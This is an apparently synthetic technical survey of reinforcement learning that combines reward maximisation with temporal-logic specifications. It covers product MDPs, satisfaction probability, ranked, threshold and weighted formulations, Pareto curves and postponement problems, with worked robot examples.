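# Combining reward maximisation with separately specified temporal-logic constraints in reinforcement learning

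## Rewards, temporal-logic formulas and the ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how events unfold over time, with exact meanings for words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Various methods give an agent both a reward to maximise and a temporal-logic formula, called the specification, that defines which behaviours are acceptable.

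Designers combine rewards with temporal-logic formulas because ordinary tasks mix requirements with preferences. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, 2023) describes a warehouse robot that must always avoid hazardous areas, eventually carry out its inspections, and return to a charging station when its battery runs low. Its owner would also like it to save fuel and move smoothly, but these are matters of degree, with no threshold for success. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* that combining everything into one number, with a penalty for each broken rule, erases the difference between what a task requires and what is merely desirable. Keeping the formula separate preserves that difference, but the designer must then decide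 how much reward the agent should give up for a better chance of satisfying the formula.

### The environment, the policy and the return

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

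A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or probabilities over actions, in each situation. In the most general case the rule may depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one always takes the same action there. The return is the total reward of a run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent's aim is to maximise its expectation:

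$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Some papers minimise a cost instead, or replace the discounted sum with a long-run average.

Every finite MDP with discounted reward has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Adding a temporal-logic formula can change this, because the agent may need to remember past events, and choosing randomly between policies may be better than following any single one.

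### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, starts from atomic propositions. These are plain statements, such as "the robot is in the office", that are true or false in each state. A labelling function L attaches to every state the set of propositions that are true there. As the robot moves, its run of states thus produces a sequence of labels, and the formula is a condition on that sequence. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (&) and "implies" (→), LTL has four main temporal operators:

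| Operator | Example | Meaning for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| next (X) | X horn | One step from now, the robot sounds its horn. |
| always (G) | G ¬hazard | The robot never enters a hazardous area. |
| eventually (F) | F inspected | At some point the robot finishes its inspection. |
| until (U) | docked U charged | The robot stays on its dock until the battery is full, and the battery does become full. |

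Nesting the operators gives more complex conditions, and their order matters. GF office means that at every moment the robot will visit the office again later, so it goes there infinitely often. FG office means that from some moment on the robot never leaves the office. The charging rule becomes G(low_battery → F charger). Standard LTL applies to infinite runs, but Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues use a variant for finite runs.

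### From a formula to an automaton

A condition on an infinite run can't be checked by waiting for the run to end, so researchers usually translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels one at a time and tracks progress towards satisfying or violating the formula. For LTL, they usually use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often.

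Voloshin and colleagues use the example of a robot that must go back and forth between an office and a coffee room forever. They write this as GF(o & XFc), where o means "in the office" and c means "in the coffee room". Fc means that the robot visits the coffee room at some point, and XFc means that it does so at the next step or later. So o & XFc holds when the robot is in the office and will later be in the coffee room, and GF requires this to hold infinitely often. The formula is equivalent to two recurring goals, GF o and GF c.

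Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, give a general recipe for merging several recurring goals into one automaton: make one copy of the machine for each goal, and pass from a copy to the next only when the run meets the current goal. Here that yields a state "seek office" and a state "seek coffee". Adding a third, "round complete", provides an accepting state. The rules are then short:

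- In "seek office", move to "seek coffee" on reading o; otherwise stay.
- In "seek coffee", move to "round complete" on reading c; otherwise stay.
- In "round complete", move to "seek coffee" on reading o; otherwise move to "seek office".

The third state is there for a reason. If "seek office" were itself the accepting state, a robot that never found the office would sit in it for ever and count as a success. (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo attach acceptance to transitions instead of states, which makes two states sufficient.)

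Suppose the building is a line of three places, with a corridor between the office and the coffee room, and at each step the robot may stay put or move to a neighbouring place. One run looks like this:

| Step | Place | Label | Automaton state after reading the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | corridor | none | seek office |
| 1 | office | o | seek coffee |
| 2 | corridor | none | seek coffee |
| 3 | coffee room | c | round complete |
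| 4 | corridor | none | seek office |
| 5 | office | o | seek coffee |

### Joining the automaton to the environment

At steps 2 and 4 the robot is in the same place but has to go in opposite directions. A stationary, deterministic policy on the three places cannot do this, because it takes the same turn in the corridor every time. The solution is the product MDP, whose states pair an environment state s with an automaton state q. If δ denotes the automaton's transition rule, the product moves as follows:

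$$P^{\times}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The environment still moves at random, and the automaton then updates its state by reading the new label. The rewards are unchanged. Three places and three automaton states make nine pairs, of which the robot can reach five. Two of those five contain the corridor, one with "seek office" and one with "seek coffee". The current pair contains all the history that matters, so a policy that looks only at that pair can turn the right way in both cases.

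The robot does not strictly need memory in this building. If it tossed a coin in the corridor to choose a room, it would still visit both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. It would waste a lot of time, but the formula sets no deadline. Making the robot faster requires a reward for speed or an explicit time limit in the specification.

For some formulas, such as FG office, a Büchi automaton has to guess the moment after which the robot never leaves the office. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton limits this guessing to one jump between two deterministic parts, and the product MDP includes the jump as an extra action the policy can choose. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) explains that with an arbitrary guessing automaton, the best guess may depend on events that have not happened yet, in which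 case the product understates what the agent can achieve. Automata that avoid this problem are called "good for MDPs", and every LTL formula has one.

### Satisfaction probability and accepting end components

A single run either satisfies a formula or violates it. A policy in a world of chance produces many possible runs, so the natural measure for a policy is its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run it produces satisfies the specification φ:

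$$\Pr(\pi \models \varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}[\tau \models \varphi]\big]$$

Here τ is a run, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it does not.

The product MDP makes this number manageable to compute for an endless task through its accepting end components. An accepting end component is a set of product states and permitted actions that meets three conditions. No permitted action can lead out of the set, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other, and the set contains an accepting state. Once inside, the agent can stay forever and visit the accepting state infinitely often.

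In the three-place building, the five reachable pairs form one accepting end component. Suppose the building also had a wet ramp as a short cut from the corridor to the coffee room, and the robot had a 1 in 100 chance of sliding from it into a basement with no way out. The ramp would not be among the permitted actions, because it can lead outside the set. A robot that took it on every round would have a probability of about 0.37 of still being at work after 100 rounds, and zero probability of going on for ever.

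As Kazemi and colleagues explain, the highest satisfaction probability therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which reduces a problem about infinite time to one of reachability. Reaching the component is not enough to satisfy the formula, however, since a robot that stays in the office forever is inside the component but still violates the formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) therefore rejects the simple scheme of giving the agent a reward of 1 for every step inside such a component, under which an idle policy could earn the maximum reward.

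### Robustness: satisfaction by degrees

A run either satisfies or violates an LTL formula. Signal temporal logic (STL), which is defined over real-valued signals, also measures by how much. Its basic statements are inequalities such as d − 0.5 ≥ 0, which means that the distance d to the nearest person is at least half a metre, and its operators apply over time intervals. The robustness ρ of a run is a real number that measures how far the run satisfies or violates the formula. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) and *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) both define it with the same rules. The robustness of an inequality f(x) ≥ 0 is the value of f(x). "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" works like an "and" over every time in its interval, so it takes the minimum there, and "eventually"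 takes the maximum.

Suppose the robot must keep at least half a metre away from people for two seconds, with one reading each second. The robustness is the smallest margin among the readings. Distances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 metres leave margins of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the robustness is 0.1. Distances of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4 metres give a robustness of −0.1, which is a violation even though the robot kept well clear at the first two readings.

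Robustness is attractive for learning because it distinguishes slight violations from severe ones, but it is no substitute for satisfaction probability. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) do not maximise expected robustness because this may favour policies that do very well on a few runs and violate the specification on many. For example, a policy with robustness 5 on one run in ten and −0.1 on the other nine has an average robustness of 0.41 and violates the specification 90% of the time, whereas a policy with robustness 0.1 on every run has a lower average but never violates it.

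### Three ways to combine reward and formula

With R(π) for the expected return and Pr(π ⊨ φ) for the satisfaction probability, researchers combine the two in three main ways. The threshold formulation maximises reward subject to a minimum satisfaction probability c:

$$\max_\pi R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\pi\models\varphi)\ge c$$

Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues use a threshold of this kind. The earlier paper by Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo sets c = 1, so the policy must satisfy the formula almost surely.

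The ranked, or lexicographic, formulation puts the formula first. It finds the policies with the highest attainable satisfaction probability and maximises reward among those alone:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi^*} R(\pi),\qquad \Pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)$$

Voloshin and colleagues adopt this form with a cost in place of the reward, and Kazemi and colleagues with a long-run average reward.

The weighted formulation adds the two together, with a weight λ that sets the exchange rate between them:

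$$\max_\pi\; R(\pi)+\lambda\,\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)$$

In practice, the second term is often a proxy for the probability of satisfying the formula. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) starts from the ranked problem and replaces this probability with a value that the agent earns by visiting accepting automaton states, because a learner only observes finite stretches of behaviour. It then turns the ranking into a weighted sum, which under certain assumptions gives the same answer once λ is large enough.

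### One example, three answers

Similar-looking formulations can differ greatly, as a small example shows. Suppose a robot has two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 and satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. The long route earns 4 and satisfies it with probability 1.

Under the ranked formulation, the robot takes the long route regardless of the rewards, because that route satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the short route with probability 0.9. The robot would make the same choice if the short route's probability were 0.9999 or its reward were a million.

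Under the threshold formulation, the robot can also choose between the two routes at random before it sets out, which is how Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues define a mixed policy. If it takes the short route with probability m, its expected reward is 4 + 6m and its satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.1m. A threshold of 0.95 allows m to be at most one half, so the best policy takes each route with equal probability and has an expected reward of 7. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers m to one tenth and the expected reward to 4.6. Between 0.9 and 1, each percentage point added to the threshold lowers the expected reward by 0.6.

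Under a weighted sum, the short route scores 10 + 0.9λ and the long route scores 4 + λ, so the short route scores higher when λ is below 60 and the long route scores higher when λ is above 60. A mix that takes the short route with probability m scores 4 + λ + m(6 − 0.1λ). This is linear in m, so no mix scores higher than the better pure route. A mix matches it only at λ = 60, where both routes and every mix score the same.

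| Formulation | Setting | Best choice | Expected reward | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | none | long route | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold | c = 0.90 | short route | 10 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | c = 0.95 | even mix | 7 | 0.95 |
| Threshold | c = 0.99 | short route one time in ten | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Weighted | λ below 60 | short route | 10 | 0.90 |
| Weighted | λ = 60 | any mix, or either route | 4 to 10 | 0.90 to 1 |
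| Weighted | λ above 60 | long route | 4 | 1 |

So no choice of λ singles out the policy that is best under a threshold of 0.95. The same difficulty arises in other constrained problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a task in which no linear combination of rewards induces the best policy. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the belief that such a combination always exists the "scalarization fallacy", because a constrained problem may need a random policy, whereas a single fixed reward always has a deterministic optimum. Grand-Clément proves the seemingly contrary theorem that when several discounted rewards share the same transition probabilities, every policy on the Pareto curve (the policies that no other policy beats on one count without losing on another) is optimal for some set of positive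 weights. The even mix fits this theorem because it is optimal at λ = 60, but every other policy is also optimal at that weight, which therefore doesn't help in choosing among them.

A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight λ during training until the agent meets the constraint. In the two-route example, λ would hover around 60 while the policy switched back and forth between the routes. Moskovitz and colleagues observed such swings when they trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. At the end of a run, it was often either walking normally or lying on the ground. The average over all of training approaches the right balance, but the last policy, which is the one people deploy, may not.

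All three formulations have drawbacks. A threshold can be impossible to meet, and Voloshin and colleagues add that thresholds are hard to set and interpret, and may be inappropriate where safety is critical. For example, the even mix reaches 0.95 only on average over the draw, and whenever the robot draws the short route its satisfaction probability is 0.9. Ranking doesn't require the designer to choose a number, but it accepts any loss of reward for any gain in probability, however slight. The weight λ depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the value of λ at which the answer switches rises from 60 to 600, while the ranked and threshold answers stay the same.

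### What "separate" can mean

Researchers often describe the specification as separate from the reward, and the word covers three different situations.

In the most common approach, someone writes the formula separately from the reward, though the same designer may well write both. Voloshin and colleagues describe this as decoupling the task specification from the choice of policy. For Shah and colleagues, the formula defines what it means to achieve the task, and the reward defines the best way to achieve it. The benefit is clarity, and the designer can still adjust either part after seeing how the agent behaves.

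A formula can also be separate because another party imposes it. A building manager may set rules for every delivery robot in the building, regardless of who owns it or what the owner rewards. The manager can state a threshold without knowing the robot's reward, but cannot sensibly choose λ, because the owner could cancel its effect by rescaling the rewards. The manager might also reject the even mix, in which the robot spends every other day on a route that breaks the rules one time in ten.

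Finally, an algorithm can infer the formula from data, typically from recorded demonstrations of good behaviour. The formula is then an estimate, and a satisfaction probability of 1 means only that the agent always satisfies the estimate. Suppose the people in the recordings took the long route because the short one was under repair that week. A formula that fits the recordings may rule out the short route, and an agent that ranks this formula above its reward will then lose 6 units of reward on every trip, even though nobody intended to forbid the short route.

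## Computing the trade-off exactly when the environment is known

A designer who knows every transition probability can compute the best policy in advance instead of learning it by trial and error. The same computation gives the exact amount of reward lost for each gain in the probability of satisfying the temporal-logic formula. The techniques come from model checking, the branch of computer science that verifies whether a system satisfies a formula. Early work there on such trade-offs considered several formulas and no rewards.

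### The Pareto curve

In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) study which combinations of satisfaction probabilities a single policy can achieve for several LTL formulas in an MDP. The Pareto curve is the set of achievable combinations in which no formula's probability can be raised without lowering another's.

In their small example, an agent has two targets, P₁ and P₂, and three actions. The first action reaches P₁ with probability 0.6 and never reaches P₂. The second reaches P₂ with probability 0.8 and never reaches P₁. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. As pairs of probabilities, the actions are the points (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). By choosing among the actions at random, the agent can achieve any weighted average of these points. The Pareto curve therefore consists of two straight segments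 that meet at (0.5, 0.5).

The slope of each segment shows how much the agent gains on P₂ for each percentage point it gives up on P₁. It gains five points between the first action and the third, but only 0.6 of a point between the third and the second. If the designer requires a probability of at least 0.6 for P₂, the best policy takes the second action with probability 1/3 and the third action otherwise, achieving a probability of 1/3 for P₁.

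The trade-off curve typically has flat pieces that meet at sharp corners. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it also has this form for long-run average costs. In that setting, each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, the policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in exactly one state, and the points in between correspond to random mixtures of those two policies.

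Listing every corner can take a lot of computation. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states and only two targets whose curves have at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. They therefore approximate the curve with a set of achievable points such that every achievable point r has a point t in the set with r ≤ (1 + ε)t. With ε = 0.01, every policy has an alternative in the set whose probabilities are at most about 1% lower in relative terms. This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. The time can be doubly exponential in the length of the formulas, but that is already true of checking a single LTL formula. Their method uses linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. According to the history in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep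 Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), later researchers developed a faster method based on value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate for each state, and tools such as MultiGain, which combines LTL formulas with average rewards.

The best policy may need both memory and randomness, even for simple targets. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, maximise the probability of one formula subject to a minimum probability for another. Both formulas are co-safe, which means that some finite stretch of a run is enough to establish that the run satisfies them. In their example the agent must reach a constraint target with probability at least 0.9 and would like to reach an objective target as often as possible. It begins in one of two states with equal probability:

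- In the first state, one action reaches the constraint target with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. After a success the agent returns to the first state. The other action leads to the objective target for good. The agent should repeat the first action until it succeeds and then take the second, which reaches both targets with probability 1 but requires it to remember whether it has succeeded yet.
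- In the second state, the agent must choose one target and stay there. It should choose the constraint target with probability 0.8.

Overall, the agent reaches the constraint target with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and the objective target with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Without randomness, it would have to always choose the constraint target in the second state, and its probability of reaching the objective target would fall to 0.5. Xuan and Wang build a product MDP that tracks both formulas, which removes the need for extra memory, and then find the optimum with an ordinary linear program.

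### Occupancy measures

Discounted reward complicates matters. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, who maximise it among policies that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1, do not search over policies directly. They search over occupancy measures, which count how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a discounted problem, the occupancy measure of a stationary policy is

$$y_{sa}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(S_t=s,\,A_t=a)$$

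The variable y_sa is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where an occurrence at step t counts as γ^t. The expected return is the sum of r(s, a) y_sa over all states and actions, which is linear in y.

A list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies a flow equation in every state:

$$\sum_a y_{sa}=\mathbf{1}[s=s_0]+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}y_{s'a'}\,P(s',a',s)$$

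The left side is the flow out of state s. The right side is the flow into s, which is the discounted flow from other states plus one unit if the run starts in s. Given a solution, the policy takes action a in state s with probability y_sa divided by the total of the y values for all actions in s.

Suppose a robot starts at a dock, and at each step it stays with probability ½ and otherwise leaves for good. With γ = 0.9, the flow equation for the dock is y = 1 + 0.9 × ½ × y, so y is about 1.82, split equally between staying and leaving. Without discounting, the expected number of visits would be 2, also split equally, so both give the same policy.

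### Why reward and satisfaction need separate measures

To include the formula in the program, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo reduce satisfying it to reaching a single state. They copy the product MDP and add a new state g that the agent cannot leave. Whenever the agent makes an accepting transition in the copy, it moves to g with probability 1 − ζ, for some fixed ζ between 0 and 1, and otherwise continues as in the original. A run has probability ζⁿ of making n accepting transitions without moving to g, so a run that would make infinitely many of them ends in g with probability 1. Conversely, any stationary policy that reaches g with probability 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

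The discounted measure y cannot express this condition, because the discounted flow into g depends on when the agent arrives. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always reaches g after 20 steps has a discounted flow of 0.12 into g. A policy that reaches g after one step with probability 0.2, and otherwise never reaches it, has a larger flow of 0.18, even though it fails 80% of the time.

A second measure, x, therefore counts visits in the copy without discounting. It obeys the same kind of flow equation without γ, and the flow into g must equal 1. x can't replace y either, because it weights early and late rewards equally and stops counting once the run reaches g, even though the real robot still collects rewards after that.

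Both measures must describe the same policy. The obvious condition is that x and y divide each state's flow among the actions in the same proportions, but writing this down involves multiplying unknowns together, which a linear program does not allow. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo instead restrict the search to deterministic policies. They introduce a binary variable Δ_sa for each state and action, equal to 1 if the policy takes action a in state s, and solve

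$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x,\,y,\,\Delta}\quad &\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,y_{sa}\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\text{the flow equations for } x \text{ and } y,\\ &\text{flow of } x \text{ into } g = 1,\\ &\textstyle\sum_a \Delta_{sa}\le 1 \ \text{ for every state } s,\\ &\Delta_{sa}=0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_{sa}=y_{sa}=0.\end{aligned}$$

At most one action per state can carry flow, and it must be the same action for both measures. Standard techniques turn the last condition into linear inequalities. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which only some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs are generally much harder to solve than ordinary linear programs.

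When the automaton guesses that the final phase of a run has begun, its jump takes up a step in the product MDP but no time in the real environment. This extra step would discount later rewards one time too many, so the method divides them by γ. A designer can also set minimum returns for secondary rewards, each with its own discount factor. Each secondary reward then needs its own occupancy measure, tied to the same binary variables.

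### Two motion-planning studies

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo tested the program on two robots in grid worlds. The first robot had to reach one of several safe cells and stay there for ever while avoiding unsafe cells. Every policy that satisfied the formula took the robot to one of three regions and kept it there. The product MDP had 30 states, and the program had 173 continuous and 86 binary variables and took less than a tenth of a second to solve. For every reward function and discount factor tried, the solution sent the robot to the region with the highest discounted reward.

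The second study was set in a nursery with a baby, an adult, a charger and a danger zone. The robot had to check on the baby repeatedly, return to the charger after each check, and never enter the danger zone. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1, so it could get stuck in the baby's cell for more than one step. That counted as disturbing the baby, and the robot then had to notify the adult.

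On a 5 × 4 grid with γ = 0.9, every action in the baby's cell earned 10 and every action elsewhere earned 2. The formula's automaton had 57 states, so the product MDP had 1,140 states and the program had 4,560 binary variables. The solver took less than ten minutes. When the researchers lowered the reward for "up" from 2 to 1, the new policy still satisfied the formula with probability 1 but chose "up" less often on its way to the baby, because the formula allowed several routes and the reward determined which was best.

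Larger nurseries gave these run times:

| Grid | Reward in the baby's cell | Binary variables | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 5,700 | 8.24 |
| 6 × 5 | 10 | 6,840 | 2.41 |
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 14,592 | 17.66 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 22,800 | 46.45 |
| 10 × 10 | 50 | 22,800 | 5,092 |

The last two rows use the same grid and formula, but raising one reward from 10 to 50 made the program about 110 times slower to solve. Solvers for mixed-integer programs search through combinations of the binary variables and discard those that cannot beat the best solution found so far, and the rewards affect how many they can discard. Problem size is therefore a poor guide to planning time. A grid of a hundred cells is also small by robotics standards.

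### Planning with partial observation

In the 2023 paper by Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues, the policy must satisfy a formula with probability at least 1 − δ instead of probability 1. The agent also receives noisy observations instead of seeing the state, so the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The formula applies to finite runs, and each run ends at a random time whose expected value is finite.

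Because runs end, satisfaction becomes an ordinary reward: the agent receives 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state at the end of the run and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this reward is the satisfaction probability. The algorithm is a Lagrangian method that repeats three steps:

1. Find a policy that maximises the expected reward plus λ times the satisfaction probability, using an existing solver for POMDPs without constraints.
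2. Estimate that policy's satisfaction probability by simulation.
3. Raise λ if the estimate is below 1 − δ, and lower it if the estimate is above, never letting λ exceed a cap B.

After K rounds, the algorithm outputs a mixed policy that chooses each of the K policies with equal probability. Suppose the formula is the only constraint, the solver and the estimates are exact, and the updates to λ use the right step size. Then the mixed policy's reward is at most 2B√(2 ln 3 / K) below the optimum. The bound on the shortfall in satisfaction probability shrinks as B grows.

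Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues varied the threshold and the cap in a grid world where the robot had to reach location a or b, and after reaching b had to visit c without first entering d. With K = 100, they obtained:

| Required probability | Reward, B = 5 | Achieved probability, B = 5 | Reward, B = 500 | Achieved probability, B = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.49 | 1.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
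| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With B = 5, each rise of 0.2 in the achieved probability lowers the reward by 0.19, so the three results lie on a straight line. A mixture of two behaviours would produce this pattern, and the researchers saw two in a run with a threshold of 0.8. The robot usually went to a and stayed there, which satisfied the formula. Occasionally it went to b and stayed there, which earned a larger reward but violated the formula.

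These results are much better than the theory guarantees. For K = 100 and B = 5, the bound allows a reward loss of about 1.5, which is more than the policy's total reward. The experiments also used a far larger step size than the theorem assumes.

In five tasks, the achieved probabilities were 0.70, 0.79, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.72, against requirements of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.70. The probability fell short in three of them, by up to four percentage points, although the paper describes it as generally exceeding the threshold. The last task involved two robots that had to avoid each other in a network of lanes, some of them one-way.

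In the third task, an obstacle stood in one of two corners, and the robot earned 4 per step in one corner and 2 in the other. Its sensor usually detected the obstacle near the less valuable corner and usually missed it near the more valuable one. In most runs the robot passed the less valuable corner first, worked out where the obstacle was, and then settled in the free corner. During planning, λ fell while the policies met the threshold. Once it was low enough, the solver returned a policy that broke the rule for extra reward, and λ rose again. The final mixed policy included these rule-breaking policies, so in a few runs the robot ignored the obstacle.

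### The postponement problem

Even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power, a best policy may not exist. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a parcel, and it earns 1 for each step it waits before delivering and nothing afterwards. If it waits N steps, its return is

$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}=\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, this is about 6.5 for 10 steps, 8.8 for 20 and 9.9 for 50. Waiting one step longer adds γ^N, so every policy that delivers the parcel earns less than some policy that delivers it later. The returns approach 10, but only a robot that waits forever earns 10, and that robot violates the formula.

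The ranked formulation fails here because all delivering policies tie on satisfaction probability and none has the highest reward. Lowering the required probability below 1 does not help, since the robot can still bring its reward closer to 10 by delivering later. Under the weighted formulation, a delivery after N steps scores 10(1 − 0.9^N) + λ, which rises towards 10 + λ as N grows but never reaches it.

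A policy's return can get arbitrarily close to the limit, but only if the policy delays long enough. A designer who asked for a return within 0.1 of the limit would get a robot that waits at least 44 steps.

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, give an example of the same kind, in which staying put earns 10 per step but staying forever violates an "eventually" formula. They conclude that an optimal strategy needs infinite memory. With discounted reward, even infinite memory isn't enough, because any strategy that satisfies the formula must leave at some finite step and would earn more by leaving later.

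The method of Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo avoids the problem by searching only deterministic stationary policies. A finite product MDP has finitely many of these, so if any satisfy the formula, some policy among those that do has the highest reward. The parcel robot has only two such policies, to deliver at once or never to deliver. The program would choose immediate delivery, with a return of 0, although a robot that counted to 20 before delivering would earn 8.8. The answer is optimal only within this class, and policies outside it can earn much more.

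Wen and colleagues limit the delay with a counter. In one experiment, two robots took turns moving on a 3 × 3 grid. One had to avoid collisions and keep returning to either of two corners, and it earned 1 whenever it stood diagonally next to the other robot. With γ = 0.9, its return could not exceed 10. They first computed a set of permitted actions that guaranteed the formula, then let the robot learn the best policy within that set. Without a counter, this set was so restrictive that the robot's guaranteed return was only 5.74. A counter that forced a visit to a corner before it reached 4 raised this to 8.09, a limit of 10 gave 9.46, and a limit of 20 gave 9.86. Learning time rose from about 10 seconds with the lowest limit to 276 seconds with the highest, because every value of the counter adds states.

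Delay is risky when runs have random finite lengths, as in the work of Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues. Suppose each run continues after every step with probability 0.99. Ignoring the time that delivery takes, a parcel robot that waits N steps before delivering succeeds with probability 0.99^N and earns an average reward of (1 − 0.99^N)/0.01, which is 100 times its probability of failure. If it must succeed with probability at least 0.9, its highest possible expected reward is therefore 10. One way to achieve this is to deliver at once in 90% of runs and never in the other 10%, so a best policy exists but need not deliver promptly.

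Under a long-run average reward, a finite delay brings no benefit because no finite number of steps affects the average. A robot that must keep returning to an office can still postpone its visits by making each absence twice as long as the last, so that the share of its time spent on visits approaches zero. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) proves that in games of this kind an optimal strategy exists but may need infinite memory, while finite-memory strategies can come within any ε > 0 of the optimum. The ranked method of Kazemi and colleagues likewise guarantees an average reward within ε of the best.

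The formula can also measure promptness. In discounted LTL, a run satisfies a formula to a higher degree the sooner it fulfils an "eventually". *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that an optimal policy with finite memory exists when all operators share one discount factor, but that an optimal policy may need infinite memory when there are several.

An agent can postpone a task for ever even without a reward for waiting. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent can move to either state at every step and must eventually reach 1. Staying in 0 for one more step never prevents the agent from reaching 1 later, so both actions always have the same value. An agent that picks any action of highest value may therefore stay in 0 for ever. A best policy does exist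 here, and the paper finds it by adding a timer set to the shortest time in which the agent can achieve the best score. The timer breaks the tie between acting now and acting later. It would not be enough for the parcel robot, which gains by waiting and needs a deadline from its designer.

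## Learning from samples to satisfy the formula first and cut cost second

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate them by trying actions. Voloshin and colleagues assume the agent has a simulator, or generative model, that returns a random next state for any state and action it chooses. They use the ranked formulation, with costs instead of rewards.

They divide cost into two parts. The transient cost J is the expected total cost before a run settles into the states where it will remain for ever. The long-run cost g is the average cost per step. Both count only the runs that satisfy the formula. With Π* again denoting the policies of highest satisfaction probability, the problem is

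$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi^*}\; J(\pi)+\lambda\,g(\pi)$$

This λ sets the relative weight of the two costs. Unlike the λ in the weighted formulation, it does not trade satisfaction of the formula against cost. Suppose a robot can satisfy its formula in region A, which costs 5 to reach and 4 per step afterwards, or in region B, which costs 20 to reach and 3 per step afterwards. The totals are 5 + 4λ and 20 + 3λ, so B is better when λ exceeds 15. For large enough λ, the best policy also has the lowest possible long-run cost, but a designer may be unable to check whether a given λ is large enough.

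### The packet-delivery example

Voloshin and colleagues motivate the separate formula with the example of a computer that must send a packet without interference. On the monitored route, a hacker reads the packet and passes it on. On the risky route, a hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. The formula is G safe, and both reading and theft are unsafe. The monitored route satisfies the formula with probability 0 and the risky route with probability 1 − p, so the ranked formulation selects the risky route.

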